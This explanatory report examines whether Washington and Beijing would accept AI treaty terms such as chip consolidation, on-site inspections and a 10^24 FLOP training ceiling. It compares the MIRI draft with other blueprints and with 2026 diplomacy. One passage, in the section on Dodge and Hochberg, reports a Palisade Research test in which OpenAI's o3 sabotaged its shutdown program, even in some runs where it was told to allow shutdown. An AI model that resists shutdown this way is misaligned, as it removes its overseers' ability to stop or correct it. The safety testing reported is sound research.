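# Would the major AI powers accept intrusive treaty terms? The feasibility debate over chip consolidation, data center inspections and development ceilings

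## What would a state have to accept on joining?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these systems by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings inside a model over weeks or months until it performs better. This takes thousands of specialized chips running together in large data centers. Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit or supervise this work. Some proposals outline institutions, while others contain numbered articles like those of an arms control treaty. None is in force. Critics doubt that Washington or Beijing would ever sign one, and much of their doubt concerns the obligations a state would take on by joining.

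The terms use two units. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, a hundred times 10^22. Computing capacity is a rate, which the most detailed drafts count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data center chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second.

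Three demands account for most of the controversy. Chip consolidation requires a state to keep AI chips beyond a small number in declared, monitored facilities. On-site access gives foreign or international inspectors the right to enter them. A development ceiling bans training above a fixed amount of computation, and sometimes certain kinds of research as well. These demands depend on one another because a ceiling cannot be verified unless someone can see what the chips are doing, and inspectors can monitor only chips whose location they know.

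### The MIRI agreement

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would most likely end in catastrophe if built with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles and explain the choices behind them. They describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

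The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the arrival of several new nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues hold that even one superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would be too many. They ask so much of states because they want to leave no unmonitored pool of computing power large enough to produce one.

Nobody in a member state may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires permission, and below 10^22 anyone may train without telling the authorities. A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By the proposal's estimate, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so a treaty could not recall them and could only stop people from retraining them on a large scale.

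To get permission for a training run, a state must report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and provide all the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. An American company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Texas would therefore need the signature of a Chinese official on site, just as a Chinese company would need an American's. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

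Consolidation applies to any linked or co-located group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is roughly the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, a member state must find every such group on its territory and move it to a declared facility. It must also file a register of chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. To move chips, the state must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed.

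The state accepts continuous verification of how the chips in its declared facilities are used. Possible methods include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the declaration was honest. Devices on the chips could also let the agreement's governing council switch them off remotely. If the technical body cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must power it down. Scher and colleagues would like to rely more on hardware and less on inspectors, but they judge that a chip's owner could still defeat remote monitoring. They expect mechanisms robust against a competent state to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors have to visit in person, although sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors.

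Members can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where they suspect a violation. Once the council approves, the host has 24 hours to grant access. No state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

A limit on computation alone would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, into training across scattered sites, and into the design and manufacture of AI chips. Each state would have to penalize its own researchers for breaking these rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the restricted fields, track their employment and place auditors inside selected organizations. Chip factories would also be monitored, and the council could cap annual production. Members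 would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement.

The burden of these terms depends on which state is joining. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so each can block a challenge inspection on its own soil and veto decisions of the technical body. Other members lack these powers and open their facilities under rules that the United States and China can amend without their vote. The technical body also passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. Taiwan, home of the company that fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, would take part through a side arrangement like the one under which it already admits nuclear inspectors.

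Scher and colleagues defend this structure as a reflection of who holds power over AI, and they allow for the council to grow. But the structure weakens verification, because the two states with the most reason to distrust each other can each block a search for a hidden site. The draft relies on their intelligence services to compensate for this.

A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in jeopardy, which is common wording in arms control treaties. But during those months it must send its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to recipients the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The authors acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they could readily find. A member also agrees in advance that others may, as a last resort, respond to work toward superintelligence with cyber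 operations or military strikes on AI hardware, and that it will not regard a measured action of this kind as provocative.

Some terms are milder than their names suggest. Under "consolidation", a large data center may stay where it is, under private ownership, if it accepts monitoring. Smaller groups of chips might have to move, but their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Existing models may still run, so OpenAI could keep offering the versions of ChatGPT that it had when the agreement began. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks remains allowed, and the technical body may license training above the ceiling for uses such as self-driving vehicles. No one has to destroy working chips. Destroying them would lengthen the time a violator needs to build a dangerous system, but the proposal rejects this option on the grounds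 that monitoring makes it unnecessary.

### Why 16 chips, and why 10^24 FLOP?

The chip limit and the training ceiling fit together through one formula:

training time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

A cluster of 16 H100s has a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, meaning that a training run achieves 40% of peak speed in practice, it reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP after about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and arrive at 7.3 days and two years. On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the monitored band within weeks but would need years to break the ceiling. Scher and colleagues consider that impractical enough to leave such clusters alone.

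By the same formula, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the ceiling in about seven hours. It could do so between periodic inspections, which is a strong argument for keeping inspectors on site continuously.

The formula also shows that the scheme is vulnerable to linked clusters. If someone hid ten clusters of 16 chips and trained one model across all of them at the same utilization, the five years would shrink to six months. This explains why the draft forbids owners to link small clusters and restricts research on distributed training.

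Better algorithms also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^23, which 16 chips could supply in under seven months. The research restrictions are meant to slow this decline. If they fail, the thresholds have to come down. The head of the technical body can change them immediately for 30 days if delay poses a security risk, and for longer with the council's approval. A state that joins when the limits are 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to accept that they could be lowered later.

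The ceiling is low compared with models already in use. According to the MIRI draft, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the permitted amount. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, by 2025, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. Many newer systems have too little public data for a confident estimate.

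The leading companies would therefore have to train at a smaller scale than they did in 2023, although improved methods would make the resulting models better than their scale suggests. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as evidence that states have accepted limits below their existing strength. The AI limits would be less severe in one respect, because the existing large models could stay in use, though nobody could build their successors.

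### Other blueprints

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement, along with the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the 16-chip limit. The two drafts differ on who makes decisions. The website's version creates an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority can send inspectors to a suspected site, so China or the United States could lose a vote about its own territory. But the agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and a run may go ahead if the agency has neither answered nor extended its review within 30 days.

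A great power would face a trade-off between the two drafts. The MIRI agreement offers it a veto but exposes its companies' code and data to its main rival. It would reveal less to that rival under the If Anyone Builds It draft, but it could be outvoted.

Other proposals would supervise frontier AI without stopping it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that governments could build up over years or decades. Each country would begin by regulating its own developers, with closer scrutiny for training runs above a threshold (10^26 FLOP at the time of writing). An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonize those national rules and monitor compliance. To press states to comply, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell the most advanced chips only to states that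 met the agency's standards. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would pool money and chips in a joint project to train frontier models in highly secured facilities.

Belfield's terms are lighter in almost every respect. Governments would track chips through a registry. Monitoring would start with published documents and move on to remote, cryptographic checks that reveal nothing about the content of a computation. Data center inspections are a long-term goal, and only for the largest clusters. Inspectors might only check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. There is no fixed ceiling, though regulators could refuse a run they thought too risky. Belfield thinks a run of 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, a hundred thousand times what the MIRI agreement would allow.

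The joint project would consolidate computing differently. It could eventually absorb private and national frontier projects, and chipmakers might come to sell their newest products only to it. The clusters would probably be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Allies would pay a share of the cost and receive access, but Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them.

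| Blueprint | Chip consolidation | On-site access | Development ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, continuous; US and Chinese inspectors approve monitored runs | Yes, 10^24 FLOP, with research limits |
| If Anyone Builds It | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, continuous, by an international agency | Yes, 10^24 FLOP, with research limits |
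| Belfield: agency and chip agreement | No; a registry and conditional chip sales | Eventually, at the largest clusters | No fixed limit |
| Belfield: joint allied project | In part; frontier training moves to shared facilities | Not at first; possible later under agreements with adversaries | No |

These lighter terms are limited evidence of what China would accept, because Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. He cites the general antagonism, Chinese objections to the export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage, and he calls a joint American and Chinese development project neither feasible nor desirable. His proposal shows what friendly governments might accept from Washington. Acceptance is a harder question for the MIRI agreement, which cannot work unless both the United States and China join.

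### The costs that MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own plan in the introduction. It would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities and ceding the American technological lead, and it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and verification could leak sensitive information.

The exceptions for medicine and other narrow uses would preserve some of the benefits of AI, but general-purpose models would stop improving through larger training runs, potentially for decades. The United States would lose its lead because the ceiling is far below what the leading companies already do. The paper estimates that lead at around six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. Inspectors' access to code and data would also create a risk of leaks.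 The draft forbids inspectors to carry storage devices or data out of a training facility and requires a log of access, but they could still pass on what they remember.

The paper offers a fuller defense on authoritarian abuse. It grants that a state could misuse centralized computing, monitored training runs and lists of researchers, but argues that an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument works only for readers who expect someone to build a superintelligence and keep it under control, and it gives those who expect ordinary AI progress little reason to accept a new system for tracking scientists.

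Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they offer a staged version that starts with smaller steps. They justify the full burden by the size of the danger, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to move governments to act. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand would have far less reason to accept the same inspections and ceiling.

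## What limits have Washington and Beijing said they would accept?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for emergencies. Neither had publicly accepted chip consolidation, on-site access or a development ceiling.

Officials in Washington and Beijing spoke of regulation, governance or cooperation in general, not in response to a particular treaty proposal, so readers have to infer what their statements imply for inspections and chips. A government can also be silent about a demand because nobody has made it, or publicly reject a term in the hope of trading its consent for concessions later.

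### Washington's position

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Much of his speech was a complaint about European rules for American technology companies, so it is weak evidence of how the Trump administration would view an arms control treaty with China. But the United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, a non-binding statement of principles that China did sign, which suggests the administration was far from accepting inspectors.

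In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. Three senior officials, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser, signed an introduction that describes "global AI dominance" as the president's vision and calls the AI race "America's to win". The plan criticizes the United Nations and other international bodies for promoting burdensome rules, and calls on American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. This objection, too, is to regulation in general. But it is hard to see how a government could pursue dominance under a development ceiling that binds it and its main rival equally.

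The administration has relied on promises from companies for safety. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Each also promises to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

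The accord is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, written for the news site Axios, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". No government appoints the auditor, and there is no single testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves.

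The outside auditor is the closest the accord comes to on-site access, but the auditor reports to the company's own board, and no foreign inspector gains the power to refuse a training run. None of the accord's four commitments limits the size of a run or requires a company to declare its chips. The signatories left room for compulsory rules, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. That would turn the companies' promises into American law, but it would not give a foreign government the right to check whether the companies kept them.

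Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the other leaders, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He added that the United States would not allow it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management.

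Trump uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean AI in general. He thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, The Korea Times explained in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An executive order of September 29 directs the government to use the new term where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The term can mislead readers who know it from the treaty debate, where it has MIRI's narrower meaning. Trump's refusal also covers today's commercial models, and his government's opening of an "SI Dialogue" with China does not endorse MIRI's fears about a future machine.

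Trump's rejection of "anything to control or stifle" AI amounts to refusing a development ceiling, whoever ran it. His phrase "globalist regulation" fits the If Anyone Builds It draft, which relies on majority votes, better than the MIRI agreement, which gives the United States a veto. It is less clear whether he also ruled out a bilateral deal in which each side only observed what the other was doing.

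### Beijing's position

Chinese leaders speak much more warmly about international governance. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls for risk assessment, safety testing and the exchange of information about threats. It also lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. A government could do all of that safety work at home and choose how much of it to report.

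At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, Chinese officials presented it as a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, and each member would be free to develop AI in line with its own circumstances. A development ceiling would take away that freedom.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization is outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Of the founders the two outlets name, only China trains frontier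 models.

A council makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Neither is an inspectorate, though the council could in principle create one because it may set up subsidiary bodies. But WAICO has also committed to respecting national sovereignty, and a reluctant member could cite that commitment to oppose inspections. An inspectorate made up of the current members would also have no right to enter an American data center.

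President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the July 2026 conference. When he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account in Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

Xi's reported remarks do not endorse a ceiling, though they may encourage supporters of a treaty, who also want to keep AI under human control and see a ceiling as the way to do it. China could claim to meet his standard by regulating its own companies, without admitting foreign inspectors. "Cooperation" is even vaguer, since it can mean anything from an annual conference to a permanent inspectorate. Supporting it does not amount to accepting inspections, and Beijing's repeated stress on sovereignty suggests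 they would be hard to negotiate.

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the first summit, held in Beijing in May, does not mention AI. The results it lists include two new boards to manage trade and investment, an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. The leaders may well have discussed AI, as a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with helping to bring it into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. But the White House evidently had no AI commitment that it wanted to advertise.

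By July the two governments were planning official talks on AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times (2026). At the September summit in Washington, the leaders established a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments also announced that they would open a communication channel for AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

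Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

Even a well-designed hotline carries only what a government chooses to share. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington quickly, which could be very valuable. But the channel would not help Washington detect a training run that Beijing wanted to hide, which is the job treaty blueprints give to inspectors. Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires a state to declare a chip, open a building to inspectors or stop a training run. They do offer a treaty's supporters a regular occasion on which American and Chinese officials could raise such terms.

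The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His wording, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), left the scope uncertain. He first spoke of "any military decisions that SI makes" and then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much smaller category.

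No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry said both countries would keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", on the same day as his speech against global regulation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The understanding therefore rests on Bessent's account. That is no reason to dismiss it, since he speaks for the administration and had just returned from the meeting, but the public record does not show that Beijing would describe the bargain the same way.

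Xi and President Joe Biden made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes it harder to interpret. Centrum.cz asks whether an officer's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The promise would then achieve little, even if a human were formally involved.

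Even a precise and binding version would not address any of the three demands. It would restrict how armed forces use AI without limiting how AI is built. The United States and China could both honor it while training ever larger models on chips that nobody else had counted. It would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can establish how much thought an officer gave to a recommendation.

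### Refusal, silence and bargaining

Arranged by demand, the public positions are as follows.

| Demand | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip consolidation | Restricts and tracks chips abroad; no offer to declare its own | No stated answer; objects to American chip controls |
| On-site access | No stated answer; companies promise to use outside auditors | No stated answer; stresses national sovereignty |
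| Development ceiling | Rejected in general terms by Trump | No stated answer; wants AI under human control |

The table contains only one clear refusal. Critics who predict that both powers would reject inspections may be right, but they are inferring how the governments would respond to an offer. The inference is stronger for Washington, because a president who opposes "anything to control" AI is unlikely to welcome inspectors who would enforce the controls. It is weaker for Beijing, because it rests mostly on the language of sovereignty. Chinese diplomats would argue from sovereignty in negotiations but might still sign a treaty that allows inspections.

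American chip policy is less hostile to monitoring than Trump's speech might suggest. The AI Action Plan recommended exploring features that reveal a chip's location, to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The next day, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

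These measures show that Washington accepts that governments may concern themselves with where chips are and who uses them, a principle on which any chip treaty depends. So far it has applied the principle to other countries. Its declaration with its partners is closer to Belfield's chip agreement among friendly states than to the MIRI agreement, which would also apply the principle to American chips.

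Some of what each side says about the other is probably bargaining talk. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Each account suggests that the speaker's side can wait while the other needs a deal. Outsiders can learn little from either about the terms each government would accept.

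The Senate would also have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote, and some members of Congress already want far stricter limits than the president does. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Her post does not show that a majority of Congress agrees, but Trump's refusal need not bind his successors.

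Official positions have already shifted once in 2026. The White House's list of results in May did not include AI, but by September the two governments had a dialogue and an incident channel on it. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue between them. As host, the United States has put deregulation first on the agenda and listed AI under innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

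## Why would a leading state accept a ceiling on its own AI development?

Trump's hostility to international limits on AI may not outlast his presidency. But some critics argue that any American government should refuse a development ceiling, because the leading country gives up the most. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under their ceiling.

### The case for refusing

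Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They oppose AI arms control in general, but they mainly criticize the action plan China published in July 2025, which contains no ceiling. They do not discuss the MIRI agreement.

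They think Beijing wants an agreement for two reasons. First, China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware that runs them, so a rule that slows everyone else would help it catch up. Second, they believe China intends to cheat. They argue that American law would hold companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it, so only the United States would slow down.

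The claim about cheating rests largely on analogy. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations of Cold War treaties. They do not examine China's record under the arms control treaties it has joined. Their stronger argument is that an American company that broke a ceiling would risk prosecution, whereas a Chinese company might break it with its government's help. The MIRI agreement tries to address this by putting American inspectors in Chinese data centers, so that compliance does not depend on Chinese courts. The inspectors would still have to find any data center that China had not declared.

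Germany's example suggests that better inspections would not ensure a response to violations. Dodge and Hochberg note that the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to respond. An American president with proof of a secret Chinese training run would face a similar choice about whether to act, and China has nuclear weapons.

Their remaining objection is that AI is an industrial capability, while arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would find nothing different in the building. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.)

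This is a serious difficulty for a treaty that bans particular uses of AI, but less so for the ceilings in the treaty blueprints, which apply to all large training runs regardless of the model's purpose. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings" either. Yet they want strict export controls on chips, cloud computing, software and skilled workers, and governments could not enforce these without tracking many of the same things. They also describe serious gaps in the existing controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

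However, leaks would do more damage to a ceiling than to an export ban. A leaky ceiling could stop American companies while China continued in secret, whereas an export ban still slows China somewhat even if it leaks, and it lets American companies carry on. This is a good reason for a government that cares mainly about its lead to prefer export controls.

But the lead may be temporary. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over the chip supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. A government that expects its advantage to fade might get better terms by negotiating while it is still ahead.

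### Open exit and secret violation

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market think tank R Street Institute published shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit, supports talks and crisis channels but opposes any binding limits. It warns that a treaty can fail in two ways. A member can leave openly and start building while its former partners are still organized around the old limits, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty. Or a member can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

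The naval treaty of 1922 shows that a leading state can accept a ceiling on its own arms. The United States proposed the limits even though it had the strongest industrial economy and could have outbuilt Japan. It agreed to scrap 30 existing or planned large warships, compared with Japan's 17, and the treaty allowed it 525,000 tons of such ships, compared with Japan's 315,000. Japan's chief delegate accepted the smaller share because he expected his country to lose an unrestricted race. The United States gave up its lead partly because Congress did not want to pay for the huge fleet that President Woodrow Wilson had planned, whereas American companies today are eager to spend more on AI.

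The treaty also collapsed more slowly than the R Street Institute suggests. The institute says Japan left in 1934 and began unrestricted construction, but Japan only gave notice that year, and the limits remained in force until the end of 1936. The United States began its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937, about a week before Japan began the *Yamato*. A clause that barred the Americans and British from building new bases across much of the Pacific is better evidence for the institute's view. It strengthened Japan's position in the region, and the Americans could not quickly make up for the lost years of construction.

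Two years' notice was useful because a battleship took years to build, but a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run a hundred times larger than MIRI's ceiling in about a month.

MIRI proposes stricter terms for withdrawal. A departing state must give up its chip clusters before it leaves, and it remains subject to the agreement's countermeasures if it then races toward superintelligence. But a great power determined to leave could keep its chips. MIRI's model for dealing with holdouts is North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered crippling sanctions. North Korea still has its bombs, which makes it a poor precedent, since MIRI believes a single violator of its agreement could kill everyone.

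The Soviet case is closer to what Dodge and Hochberg fear. The Soviet Union employed more than 30,000 people in the largest known biological weapons program, hidden behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. It had worked on such weapons for decades before it signed the convention and then expanded that work, so the R Street Institute is wrong to say that the program began after signing. Western governments also had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, so the institute goes too far in claiming that the other parties never saw the violation coming. But those governments badly underestimated the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain in 1989.

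The convention had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence of how a treaty with inspectors would perform. It does show that a large state can hide a big program for years. The United States also gave up less than it might seem, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. An American government that stopped training frontier models would give up something it badly wanted.

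Whether China could hide an AI program as well as the Soviet Union hid its laboratories depends partly on what inspectors look for. The R Street Institute says that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, but the blueprints would count chips and FLOP instead. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places AI data centers between missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, and industrial fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centers are hard to conceal because they use a great deal of power and specialized equipment, but the same building can serve commercial, scientific and military customers.

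FLOP, like naval tonnage, is an imperfect measure. Better algorithms weaken any limit based on FLOP, and Daley notes that some models perform better when they spend more computation on each answer, with no new training. In the 1920s and 1930s, Italy built cruisers that exceeded the naval treaty's tonnage limit.

### If both sides could lose everything

The arguments so far assume that a country is better off finishing the race first, which MIRI disputes. It argues that a six-month lead does the winner no good if it builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, because its own citizens would die along with everyone else.

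The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely this outcome is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about a future in which AI outperforms people at every task, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These are opinions, and most of the surveyed researchers gave a figure below 10%. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would act, although neither government was worried enough to act in 2025.

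Even a worried government might keep racing, because if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would soon take the lead and the danger would remain. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that each side would prefer everyone to stop but gains little from stopping by itself. They add that if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

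MIRI hopes to prevent this by denying chips to outsiders. American companies design most AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines needed to print their finest features. But MIRI acknowledges that if one country raced to build superintelligence, others might abandon the agreement and do the same because they were not sure they could stop it.

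Dodge and Hochberg take some of the danger seriously. They describe a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, of whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is very important. They recommend that the United States go as quickly as possible while denying the technology to rivals, but this would not help if the uncontrollable model were American.

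### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers are invented and represent no government's actual preferences.

Suppose that two states, a leader and a laggard, are racing to build advanced AI. Winning is worth 100 points, parity 50, losing 0 and a catastrophe −500. Without a ceiling, the leader wins with probability 0.7 unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *q*. A ceiling produces parity and removes the risk of catastrophe, but monitoring costs each side 10 points. The leader's expected payoffs are then:

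no ceiling: (1 − *q*) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0) − 500*q* = 70 − 570*q*

ceiling: 50 − 10 = 40

The leader prefers the ceiling to racing if 40 is greater than 70 − 570*q*, which means the risk *q* must exceed 30/570, or about 5.3%.

The laggard has a 0.3 chance of winning, so the race is worth 30 − 530*q* to it. It prefers the ceiling, worth 40, even when there is no risk of catastrophe. This fits Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion that China wants limits because it is behind, although the laggard in this example does not plan to cheat.

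The leader's threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Risk of catastrophe above which the leader accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| Leader's chance of winning is 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Leader's chance of winning is 0.9 | 8.5% |
| Monitoring costs 30 points | 8.8% |
| Ceiling removes only half the risk | 10.2% |
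| Catastrophe is worth −5,000 | 0.6% |
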